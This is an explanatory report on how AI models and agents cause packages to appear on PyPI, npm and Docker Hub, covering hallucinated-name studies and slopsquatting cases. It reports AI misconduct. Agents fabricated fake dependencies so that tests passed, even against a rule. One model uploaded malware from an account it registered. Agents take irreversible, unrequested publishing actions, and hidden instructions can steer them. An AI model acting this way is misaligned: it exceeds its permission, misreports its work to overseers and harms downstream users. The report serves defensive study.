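# Packages that AI agents create on public registries, and why removing them does not undo them

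## Package registries and irreversible side effects

A package registry is a public service from which software tools download packages, or bundles of reusable code, by name. The Python Package Index (PyPI) hosts Python packages, npm hosts JavaScript packages, and Docker Hub hosts container images, which bundle a program with nearly everything it needs to run. Most modern software depends on such registries, usually more than its developers realize, because a package can require other packages, which require others in turn.

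AI models can cause packages to appear on these registries by recommending a package that does not exist, after which a stranger registers the name. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by running commands and using tools, can also publish a package itself. Other people's computers can download these packages soon after they are published, and removing a package from the registry does not delete those copies.

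### From publishing to installing

Almost anyone can publish a package on PyPI. Its policy on names, a Python Enhancement Proposal (a design document for the Python community), invites all users to upload at their own risk. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, a publisher needs an account, a verified email address and a second login factor, such as a code from a phone app. The publisher then creates an API token, a long string that the upload tool sends instead of a password. A token can cover every project in the account or just one.

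Such a token is a publishing credential, and whoever holds it can upload. PyPI demands the second factor when someone logs in on the website, whereas the upload tool needs only the token. To the registry, then, the owner, a thief and a program acting on the owner's machine all look alike. (Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived one for a named build workflow.)

Next the publisher packages the code. In the Python Packaging User Guide's official tutorial, *Packaging Python Projects*, one command produces a source distribution, which holds the code roughly as the author wrote it, and a built distribution, which an installer can copy into place. A second command uploads both archives.

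A publisher can give a package almost any name that nobody has taken. PyPI rejects a new name if it clashes with a module in Python's standard library, if it is confusingly close to an existing project's name, if the administrators have prohibited it, or if another user has registered it without releasing anything. None of these rules requires the publisher to have any connection with what the name suggests. Names are first come, first served, and in PyPI's long-standing upload process, a publisher claims one by uploading a first file. According to *PEP 694*, a draft Python Enhancement Proposal to replace that process, this leads people to upload near-empty "stub" packages just to hold a name. The existing process also has no staging step, so nobody can test a release on the index before it becomes public.

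npm works along similar lines, with two differences that matter here. It offers scopes, which are prefixes tied to an account: as npm's *About scopes* explains, two organisations can each have a package with the same name so long as each puts its own prefix in front. A stranger cannot publish under someone else's prefix. Names without a prefix are still first come, first served. The other difference is recent. Under the change in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) (GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs npm), npm scans each new package before anyone can install it. The wait is typically about five minutes and can reach fifteen or more at busy times.

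To install a package, a user types a short command containing its name. The installer, usually pip for Python, looks up the name, picks a version (by default the newest one that fits) and downloads it with everything it depends on, without the user approving each item. One reason npm gives for its rules on security tools is that people don't browse npm packages for research, and their machines typically install and execute them automatically, often as dependencies of something else.

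Package installers have tended to run code as well as download it. Install-time code runs when a package is installed, before anyone has used it. According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip's default behaviour "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The risk comes mainly from source distributions. *Use “pip install” safely* explains that installing a source package may execute a setup script containing any Python code, while installing a built package only unpacks it and moves the files to their destinations. pip prefers the built version and uses the source version if no built one exists. The publisher chooses which files to upload, and so has considerable influence over whether code runs on the user's machine during installation, unless the user has set pip to refuse source distributions.

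On npm, the same thing happened through install scripts, which ran by default until this year. Nesbitt (2026), in *npm's defaults are bad*, complained that every direct and indirect dependency could run any code during installation, although very few packages needed to. Two rival installers, pnpm and Bun, already blocked the scripts. npm followed in July 2026. From version 12, it runs dependencies' install scripts only if the project has explicitly allowed them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

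The new default offers limited protection, because a project that imports a malicious package still runs its code, just a little later. The default does protect a machine that installs the package but never uses it, and a project that picks up the package as a dependency of a dependency but never loads it.

### Container images

Unlike PyPI and npm, Docker Hub distributes container images. An image consists of layers, each holding part of a file system, and different images can share layers. Docker expects most users to build their own images on top of a base image from Docker Hub, so one published image can end up inside many others.

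A user asks Docker for an image by name and, optionally, by tag, a label such as "24.04" or "bookworm". Without a tag, Docker assumes "latest". Publishers normally deliver updates by attaching an existing tag to a newer image, so two people who run the same command a week apart may get different software. PyPI prevents this for individual files by never allowing anyone to reuse a file name, even after the owner has deleted and recreated the project. A file with a given name is therefore either the same as before or missing.

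Container users who want that guarantee have to request an image by digest instead of by tag. A digest is a cryptographic fingerprint of the image's content, and Docker's *Image digests* describes it as immutable, since any change to the content produces a different digest. But a user who pins an image to a digest stops receiving security fixes until somebody changes the digest by hand.

Pulling (downloading) a Docker image only copies it. The code inside runs when someone starts a container from the image or uses it as a base for building another image. Docker has no close equivalent of npm's install scripts, but people usually pull an image to run it.

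### Side effects, and which of them are irreversible

A side effect here means a change to the world that the task did not call for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses the term more loosely. Its examples include sending emails, deleting files and buying tickets, even though a user may well have asked for the tickets. OpenAI instructs its models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer steps they can easily reverse themselves. It also instructs them to treat side effects as real even when the models are probably in a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise.

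A change is irreversible if the party that caused it cannot restore the earlier state. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in how a program handles dates, and the agent edits a file on the programmer's laptop. If the edit is bad, the programmer can undo it or restore the old version from the project's history. But suppose the agent also publishes its date-handling code on PyPI so that the program can fetch it from there. This is a side effect, because nobody asked for it. The programmer notices an hour later and deletes the project. If a dozen machines have downloaded the code by then, their copies remain, and the programmer has no access to those machines and probably doesn't know whose they are.

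*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering across sessions, describes an agent's effects on outside systems as often having "no literal undo", because the agent does not own those systems. The nearest substitute is compensation, a further action that makes the result acceptable without restoring what was there before. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by how far one can roll them back, classes an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when its cost is prohibitive. For a published package, compensation might be a warning notice or a corrected version, but neither reaches someone who installed the package once and never looked at it again.

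An upload can be nearly harmless or beyond repair depending on who downloads it before it is removed, and an agent cannot know which when it uploads. That seems a good reason to treat every upload to a public registry as irreversible, even though many will never be downloaded.

Deleting a package doesn't return the registry to its earlier state either. PyPI describes the deletion of a project, release or file as permanent, and even its administrators cannot reverse it. The names of deleted files cannot be reused, but the name of a deleted project becomes available to any other user.

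### Three routes onto a registry

An AI model can cause a package to be published on a public registry in three main ways, which differ in who publishes it and under whose account.

In the first route, a model names a package that does not exist, an error called a package hallucination, and someone else registers the name. Nesbitt explains that a model writing code predicts likely text rather than looking packages up in a list, so a plausible name may not belong to a real package. Registries give names to whoever registers them first, so anyone can claim an invented name. Deliberately registering a name because models tend to invent it is called slopsquatting. The model publishes nothing and needs no account. Checks on who may open an account do little against this route, since the person registering the name can be an ordinary user requesting an unclaimed name.

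Route 1 offers some protection as long as a person sees the model's suggestion before the package is installed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should decline to act, makes the general point that a reader can notice a chatbot's mistake and discard it before anything outside the conversation changes, whereas an agent with tools acts on the same mistake and changes external state. Nesbitt doubts that readers provide much protection, observing that people rarely verify a package name beyond seeing whether the install succeeded.

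An agent can open its own registry account and publish from it. Like a person, it needs an email address, a second authentication factor and a token. PyPI says its email requirement makes it harder to create many accounts automatically, but an agent may need only one. Willison (2026) recounts that a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic registered a PyPI account and uploaded malware from it during a 2026 security test. The person who set the task may not know the account exists, and so cannot delete what the agent published from it.

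The third route is publishing with credentials that already exist. A developer may leave a token where the agent can use it, and the agent publishes something the developer didn't intend. An outsider may hide instructions in a web page or file, which the agent reads and follows. An outsider may also copy the token and upload the package themselves. These cases are morally very different, but they belong together because each time the registry receives a valid upload from an account in good standing, and because the remedies overlap.

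Route 3 is also likely to reach more people than the other two. A package under a new name reaches only those who ask for it, while a new version of an established package reaches everyone whose installer fetches the latest. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two hijacked Python packages reports that most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, but that malware inserted into widely used packages, often with stolen tokens, is more troublesome. This malware collects more tokens from the machines it infects, and attackers use them to publish again. One route can therefore lead to another. If an agent installs a slopsquatted package (Route 1), the agent's owner may lose a token to it, which attackers can then use for a Route 3 upload.

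### Unwanted packages that are not malicious

A package can be unwanted without being malicious. The date-handling code in the example above might work well, but the package still occupies a name that nobody meant to claim. It may also contain code that its owner meant to keep private, and strangers may come to depend on it even though no one maintains it.

Registries mainly look for malicious packages, which is understandable given the volume. PyPI says its users create about 700 to 800 new projects a day, and it relies on outside security researchers to scan them and report what they find. PyPI's examples of a valid malware report include names that imitate popular packages, data theft and deliberately unreadable code. npm also automatically scans packages for malware before release.

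Both registries have rules against useless packages. PyPI's policy, as quoted by adamcysec in *PyPI's Terms of Use*, allows the removal of spam and of packages that are empty or have no functionality. npm's *Dispute Resolution* forbids squatting on package names, and treats a name as squatted if the package has "no genuine function". According to the same page, npm does not proactively scan for such packages, so enforcement depends on complaints.

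PyPI does act on a nuisance when it gets large enough. After a spam campaign in which more than 250 new accounts published over 1,500 projects, PyPI removed all the projects and blocked new registrations from the email domain the spammers had used. It can also quarantine a project, which stops anyone from installing it while staff review it. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), administrators quarantined about 140 reported projects in the feature's first months and cleared only one. Its owner had broken the rule against obfuscated code and fixed the problem when asked.

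A single working package that an agent left behind by accident would probably trigger none of this. It contains no malware for a scanner to find, and because it does something, it may not count as squatting. PyPI says it aims to keep ordinary content accessible indefinitely, in the form its owner published.

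## How often models name packages that do not exist

A language model writes code by predicting likely text, one word or piece of a word at a time, without looking up package names. Package names follow patterns. An add-on for a framework usually starts with the framework's name, and the same few words appear in thousands of names. A model trained on those names learns these patterns, so it can assemble a name that looks right but belongs to no package.

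Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, records a typical case. A prompt asked for code to set up a monitoring toolkit. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, loaded a package called `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, alongside `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. (The name is safe to print because its prefix belongs to an existing project.)

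In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 study for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that models invent package names more often when a task calls for new or obscure libraries, for which they have few real examples to draw on. Models then combine familiar word fragments or use a name from another programming language's registry.

Few of the invented names are misspellings of real ones. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, counted how many single-character changes separate each invented Python name from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, and almost half were at least six away. About 9% were real npm packages that the model had offered as Python ones. Only 0.17% were packages that had once existed on PyPI and since disappeared, though the researchers had expected to find many.

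In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, code that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. A model that assumes the names match will sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. A researcher who makes the same assumption will count correct code as an error.

### How researchers count invented names

Researchers give a model a large set of coding prompts, extract the package names from its answers and compare them with a list of the names on the registry. They then calculate:

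*package hallucination rate = names missing from the registry list ÷ all names the model gave*

A name counts each time the model gives it.

Package names are hard to extract from generated code because import statements don't determine which package the code needs. Spracklen and colleagues took names from explicit install commands when there were any, but only 7% of the output had them. So they also gave each piece of code back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code required, and separately asked which packages would help with the original task. A model may do better on one question than on the other. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a follow-up on training models not to name nonexistent packages, reports separate rates for the two.

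A made-up example shows how much the measured rate depends on the package list. Suppose a model answers five prompts in April, naming twelve packages in one answer and two in each of the other four, for a total of twenty names. The researchers check them against a PyPI package list they downloaded in January. Four names, all from the long answer, are missing from the list, so the rate is 4/20, or 20%.

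One of the four names is `json`, which comes with Python and so never appears on PyPI. Another belongs to a package that its developer published in March, after the researchers downloaded their list but before the model answered. Only the other two are invented, so the true rate is 2/20, or 10%. Suppose the researchers instead count `json` as valid and check the other names against the live registry in the autumn. If somebody has registered one of the two invented names by then, the researchers get 1/20, or 5%, from the same answers. Ideally, researchers would compare each name with the registry as it stood when the model answered, because an old list overstates the rate and a late check understates it.

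The rate of invented names also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a model gives five answers that name 20 packages in total, and the only two invented names are in one long answer that lists 12. Then 10% of the names are invented, 20% of the answers contain an invented name, and the average share of invented names per answer is 3.3%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that 63.1% of the Rust packages named by one small Qwen model were invented, but the average per answer was 39.8%, because the model's longer lists had a higher share of invented names.

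The same study measured how the rate of invented names changes when researchers leave standard-library modules like `json` off the list of valid names. Across eight small models, the rate for Python was 24.7% with those modules on the list and 32.3% without them. Djire and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations systematically overstated the problem. Whether an evaluation did so probably depends on how it extracted names, because Churilov searched 3,445 supposedly invented names for standard-library modules and found none.

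In the early versions of the paper, Churilov checked answers from April 2026 against package lists from 2025. In November 2026, Churilov rechecked every name against the live registries, using creation dates to see whether each package had existed when the model named it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented names fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Outdated lists explain only 51 of the 296 removals. Another 189 were correct imports of real packages whose install name differs from the import name, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, so figures quoted from the earlier versions are too high.

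### The 2024 baseline

Most later work uses the study by Spracklen and colleagues, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, as a baseline. They tested 16 models, 14 in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only. Half the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The tested models produced 576,000 code samples and 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were not on the registry lists of 10 January 2024. These invented names included 205,474 distinct ones.

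The commercial models named nonexistent packages at an average rate of 5.2%, and the open models at 21.7%. The three commercial models were all from OpenAI, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The best open model had a rate of 13.63%. An earlier blog post by the researcher Bar Lanyado reported 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, compared with 5.76% and 4.05% in this study, which is a good reason not to compare rates across studies too closely.

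Spracklen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, since some invented names may already have been on the registry when they downloaded the lists. That would make the figures too low, but the other errors described above would make them too high, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

To test whether the same invented name comes back, they sampled 500 prompts that had produced one, using four of the models, and ran each prompt ten more times. The name returned in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts, in only some reruns for 18%, and in none for 39%. Many invented names are therefore stable errors that a given model will make for anyone who asks a similar question, so an outsider can predict them and register them in advance.

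The stability also limits how much it helps to make the model less random. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. Spracklen and colleagues found that invented names became more common as they raised the temperature, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum setting. But for the OpenAI models, lowering it from the usual setting of around 1 to 0 helped only slightly. At 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so if the wrong name is the most likely one, the model will write it every time.

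Different models mostly invented different names. Of the distinct invented names, 81% appeared in only one model's output, even though the sample included several models from the same families.

The researchers chose these models from a January 2024 ranking, and several were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The 21.7% figure is still widely cited, but it applies to older models that few professional developers would choose today.

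### Current models and the shrinking range

Churilov first published the replication in May 2026. It reuses the prompts from the 2024 study, 39,969 of them, on five models: two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model is the only open one. Each model answered each prompt once in late April, for 199,840 answers in total (five are missing). The corrected rates, in percent, are:

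| Model | Python names | JavaScript names | All names | Answers containing an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst on one measure and best on the other. It gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. The differences between the bottom three models in the "all names" column are small enough to be due to chance.

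The range in the title runs from the best model's rate to the worst's. In 2024, it ran from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to an average of 21.7% for the open models, some of which were worse still. In 2026, it runs from 3.63% to 5.02%. The range narrowed because the worst models improved a lot. The best models name nonexistent packages about as often as they did two years ago, although they have become far better at programming in general.

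Churilov suggests that the gap between open and closed models has disappeared at the frontier, that cleaning up training data may have stopped yielding gains, and that companies now train their models in similar ways. Churilov more or less acknowledges that these are guesses. The choice of models probably explains a good part of the change. Most of the open models in the 2024 study had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and DeepSeek V3.2 is many times that size, so size may have made more of a difference than openness.

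The floor of about 3.6% is also uncertain. The earlier study asked the models for lists of packages, whereas Churilov read the names straight from the code, so the near match with GPT-4 Turbo may be partly coincidence. The prompts have been public since January 2025, and if they have entered training data, the 2026 rates are too low. The synthetic prompts also produced about twice as many invented names as the Stack Overflow questions. These rates may not hold for the stronger models released since April.

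Two of the older patterns have reversed. Every model now invents package names more often for Python than for JavaScript. Claude Haiku 4.5 also invents them less often than the larger Sonnet, whereas the 2024 study had linked smaller models with more invention. Churilov withdrew an earlier explanation for Haiku's result and now has none.

Probably the most worrying result is that all five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. (The count was 127 in earlier versions; most of the names since dropped came from correct import statements.) Just over half of the 104 differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Churilov suspects that the models learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often call a package by an informal name, and that they overextend naming conventions in the same way. If so, a company that retrains its own model won't stop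 the others from inventing the shared names. Four of the npm names use a prefix that an organisation owns, and PyPI blocks some names, but anyone who registered one of the rest could reach users of several companies' models at once.

### Small models that people run themselves

The improvement in the best models hasn't reached small ones. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters, and their overall rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen. Within each family, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one's. Some developers use small models because they are cheap to run or to avoid sending their code to another company.

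In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a local way to reduce invented package names. They wrote 300 Python requests by hand and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, and a detector checked every package name in the resulting code. If the detector flagged a name, the model tried again, and if it failed again, the larger Llama 3.3 70B took over. The small model produced clean code on the first attempt for 62% of requests. Retrying and switching models raised that to 76%.

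The share of runs free of names that don't exist must be somewhat higher than 76%, because the detector also flags packages that exist but look suspicious, and about half of the flagged names were already on PyPI. The requests were also much harder than ordinary work, since 105 of the 300 were deliberate attempts to provoke an invented name. The small model ran out of retries 73% of the time on the most direct of these attempts, but never on data engineering tasks.

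Retries fixed only about a quarter of the failures, and the larger model fixed only about a sixth of those that remained. Raj and Sahu raised the temperature for each retry. This may stop a model from repeating the same name but, judging by the 2024 results, also makes it more likely to invent a new one. They say the larger model did poorly because it came from the same family as the smaller one, and they recommend pairing models from different companies.

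### Agents that can look things up

Everything so far concerns a model that writes an answer and stops. A coding agent can also search the web, check whether a name exists on the registry, or run the install command and read the error, so it has several chances to catch an invented name before the user sees it. But it can also install the wrong package before the user has seen its name, because a successful install shows only that somebody has registered that name.

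Park compared bare models with coding agents in 2025. A model wrote 100 web-development tasks, each requiring several recently released Python libraries, and eleven bare models attempted all of them. Most answers contained no invented package names, but occasionally one contained two to four. Park then took the ten tasks with the most invented names and ran them by hand on three agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the bare models. Cursor, which had extra tools for looking up documentation and searching the web, invented the fewest, but all three agents invented some.

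The halving probably overstates how much better the agents did. Park picked the ten tasks on which the bare models had done worst, and some of those poor results were bound to be chance, so the same models would have looked better on a second attempt too. Also, in three of the five failures that Park prints in full, the model that wrote the task had made up the missing libraries and told the agent to use them. An agent that goes along with this has still failed, but failing to question an instruction is different from inventing a name unprompted.

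Bare models also invent more packages when their prompts contain fabricated names, by up to 45 percentage points in tests by Djire and colleagues. Real prompts could contain such names, since people copy package names from old forum posts and, increasingly, from other models.

None of Cursor's three added tools queried PyPI directly, and some of its remaining errors were JavaScript packages from its search results that it recommended for Python. A web search can confirm that a name is in use somewhere without showing that it exists on the registry the user will install from.

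Agents that can check a package name don't always do so. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents told to set up a project follow its installation instructions without questioning the package names, although the same models detect the attack when asked. Similarly, three of the four 2024 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested on this could tell their own invented names from real ones more than 75% of the time.

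An agent that hits an error when installing a package may not report it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested setup agents on projects that required a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. Without a rule against it, one agent, SetupX, wrote a fake replacement in all 16 runs, which let the project's tests pass. With an explicit rule, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. A simpler agent that had both the rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem faked nothing in 16 runs. The experiments didn't measure how often agents invent package names, and the replacements stayed on the local machine. But the results suggest that a failed install is a less dependable safeguard than it seems, unless the agent has an acceptable way to give up.

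Churilov did not test agents, so the 2026 rates can't be used to update Park's comparison.

### Blocking invented names as the model writes

Other remedies try to make the model invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues trained one DeepSeek model further on answers free of invented names, which cut its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell by half. Adding the names of relevant real packages to the prompt lowered the rate only to 12.2%, but did less harm. Results for that method vary a lot. In tests by Djire and colleagues, it lowered the average rate across eight models from 29.7% to 18.1%, but raised the rate for JavaScript in seven of them.

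*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses software to prevent a model from writing any package name that isn't on a list of existing packages. This is possible because whether a package name exists has a definite answer, unlike most of what models get wrong.

1. Before anyone uses the model, PackMonitor turns the list of PyPI names (706,618 of them in the experiments) into an automaton, a kind of map showing which characters may follow any given beginning of a name. It saves the map for reuse.
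2. While the model writes, a parser follows the output and does nothing until it reaches a `pip install` command inside a block of code.
3. From that point, PackMonitor checks every token the model could write next. It keeps those that continue towards at least one name on the list and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. The model can end the name only when what it has written is a complete name on the list. PackMonitor then does the same for the next package in the command, and goes back to waiting when the line ends.

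Suppose the list contains only `numpy`, `numba` and `requests`, and the model has written `pip install num`. It must continue with "py" or "ba", even if it assigned another ending a higher probability. It can't stop there, because "num" is not on the list.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using a second model to generate prompts likely to provoke invented package names. PackMonitor reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from 3.3–8.4% to zero. The models' programming scores did not change, as expected, because PackMonitor only acts on install commands.

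PackMonitor made answers take 7% to 28% longer. In the slowest case, an answer took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Saving the map avoids a longer delay, because building it takes over four seconds and loading it takes less than a tenth of a second. PackMonitor has to intervene at each token, so people who use a model through a company's website can't add it themselves.

The zero follows almost directly from PackMonitor's design, and it is only as reliable as its list of packages. If the list is a month old, the model cannot name a package released last week and may instead name a different real package that doesn't do the job. An old list also still permits packages that their owners have since deleted, and on PyPI anybody can then claim those names. Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing the list regularly. But a fresh list includes any packages attackers have registered, so PackMonitor accepts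 an invented name once someone claims it. A hand-picked list of trusted packages would avoid this, but somebody would have to maintain it.

The experiments also cover only `pip install` commands in chat answers. Python projects commonly list their packages in a requirements file, which pip reads when somebody sets up the project. The current version of PackMonitor would not stop an agent from writing an invented name into such a file.

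## Slopsquatting: when someone registers the invented name

An invented package name does little harm while nobody owns it, because the install command fails. Once somebody registers the name, the same command installs whatever that person uploaded.

Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, described this attack in 2023 and called it "AI package hallucination". The name "slopsquatting" (from "slop", slang for careless AI output) dates from April 2025. According to Nesbitt, Seth Larson, the Python Software Foundation's developer-in-residence, suggested it while the two were discussing developers who try to install packages that don't exist, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Willison (2025) shared Nesbitt's definition on 12 April, in which a model invents a name and "a bad actor registers it maliciously". Security companies now use the word more loosely. Some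 apply it to harmless registrations by researchers, and some to almost any malicious package with a plausible name, which makes real cases hard to count.

### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Slopsquatting resembles typosquatting, an older attack in which someone registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for people to type it by mistake. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas gives the example of `crossenv`, which an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people looking for `cross-env`. npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones, but this stops only some invented names, since most are not close misspellings of existing ones.

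Dependency confusion works even when the package name is correct. Suppose a company keeps version 1.2.0 of a package called `acme-utils` on its private registry, and an attacker publishes another `acme-utils` on npm as version 99.0.0. If the company's installer checks both registries and prefers the higher version, it fetches the attacker's package. Security researcher Alex Birsan publicized the attack in February 2021, after using it to get into more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting it. Attackers still use the method. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes packages that appeared on npm in late May 2026 under prefixes copied from companies' internal package names.

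In slopsquatting, the user or agent types the name correctly and the installer looks in the right place, but the model made up the name. The malicious package looks much the same in all three attacks, which makes investigation harder. Nesbitt also points out that the attacks could overlap if a model learned the name of a company's private package from leaked code and suggested it to someone, but calls this speculative and knows of no case.

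### The huggingface-cli package

`huggingface-cli` is the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The correct install command was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, but models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`. PyPI had no package of that name. In December 2023 Lanyado, by then at Lasso Security, registered the name and uploaded an empty package.

In March 2024, Lanyado reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the package had drawn more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. To estimate how many downloads came from security scanners, which download new packages automatically, Lanyado had also uploaded a dummy package under a nonsense name.

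Several large companies had the wrong command in their own repositories. The installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included it by February 2024, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Anyone who followed those instructions installed Lanyado's package, even if they had never asked a model for help.

The experiment shows that many people will install a package under such a name, but it is weaker evidence that AI led them to it. The tool really is called `huggingface-cli`, so a person could easily guess the wrong install command without AI. Lanyado did not trace any download to a model's answer, and the correction for scanner downloads is based on one dummy package. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news summary of the experiment, reports a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads from December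 to March and describes their cause as unclear.

Attackers also cannot register some invented names. Lanyado found that many of the .NET packages that models invented began with prefixes reserved for companies such as Microsoft. Go has no central registry where an attacker could claim a name. An early list contained Python names that all five tested models had invented, and PyPI's security team told Churilov that outsiders could register 41 of them.

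### The react-codeshift package

The name `react-codeshift` spread widely before anybody registered it. It appeared in agent skills, which are text files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced it to a single commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to a public GitHub repository, apparently without human review. At least two of them included instructions to modernise code by running `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. The model seems to have combined the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

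Other developers copied the repository, including its skills. About a hundred copies kept the file in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on npm on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package. By then 237 repositories mentioned the name, none of them prominent.

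The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. Eriksen says a package nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and mirrors, and none after that, and concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, but five days is a short record, and download counts don't separate agents from people who copied the command.

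The skills used `npx`, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. It asks for confirmation first, but Eriksen expects that agents, like most people, will just agree. npm's new default against install scripts wouldn't help much, because the command's purpose is to run the package.

### How an invented name becomes lasting

A wrong name in a chat answer usually disappears with the conversation. Once somebody saves it in a file that other agents read, no model has to invent it again:

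1. A model writes a set of instructions containing the invented name.
2. Somebody publishes the file without trying the command.
3. Other people copy the file into their own projects.
4. A different agent, perhaps running a much better model, reads a copy and runs the command.

Lower hallucination rates help with the first step but not the fourth. An agent that would never invent `react-codeshift` may still install it when a skill file says to, since coding agents tend to follow setup instructions without questioning the package names. Correcting the original file doesn't correct its copies. Once `huggingface-cli` was in Alibaba's instructions, it could reach people the same way.

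Later models may also learn the name from the files, since the public text that companies collect for training now includes instructions written by models. Nobody seems to have traced a particular name through this process, so this remains a guess.

Agents can fetch skills as well as packages, and models invent names for skills too. In a test for *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), a coding agent in an isolated environment recommended a skill that a model had made up. When told to install it, the agent found and installed the researchers' harmless placeholder.

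### The evidence for malicious cases

Researchers registered both `huggingface-cli` and `react-codeshift`, and neither package did anything. Showing that a malicious package was slopsquatting would require a record of a model inventing the name before anyone registered it, and some sign that the publisher chose the name for that reason.

The best-known possible case is the PhantomRaven campaign. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* (2025) reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and said that the publisher had chosen the names to exploit AI hallucinations. The evidence is that a model might suggest these names. For example, one package was `unused-imports`, whereas the real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi Security does not show a model suggesting any of the names. It also says that some people installed the packages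 on an AI's recommendation, but does not show how it knows this.

`unused-imports` has good explanations that don't involve an AI inventing the name. ESLint, the tool that the real package extends, has long let users leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in their settings, so a developer could easily mistake the short form for the package's name. The version number also suggests dependency confusion. OSV's *MAL-2025-48781* (2025), the package's record in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, lists version 9.9.0. A high number helps in dependency confusion because the installer may pick the higher version of two packages with the same name. A slopsquatter doesn't need a high number because there is no competing package.

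Other companies read the campaign differently. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to the list and described them as impersonating brands such as Adobe and Airbnb, without mentioning invented names. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more, published between November 2025 and February 2026. They call the naming slopsquatting, but say one large group of names relies on developers forgetting the prefix that npm puts before an organisation's packages, which is a human mistake.

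Whether the publisher meant harm is also disputed. Misal and Raj of the security company Endor Labs added in March 2026 that the packages allegedly came from a known security researcher. The publisher contacted them, denied any malicious intent and said the aim was to show organisations that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj objected that the packages collected far more data than a demonstration required and were not labelled as research, but they softened the wording of their article.

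A larger campaign in August 2026 has an even weaker link to AI. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses the term in its title but says the names may be randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) attributes the same packages to automation that combined a few recurring terms with other words. Neither report links any of the names to an AI model. Durnas believes slopsquatting attacks are already happening but concedes that Aikido can't prove what attackers intend with such names.

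Churilov took 2,282 names that models had definitely invented in April 2026 and checked in November whether anyone had registered them. Of these, 25 (about 1%) had been registered. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of those packages. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one of them described it as a reservation. The last, on npm, contained malware, and npm removed it.

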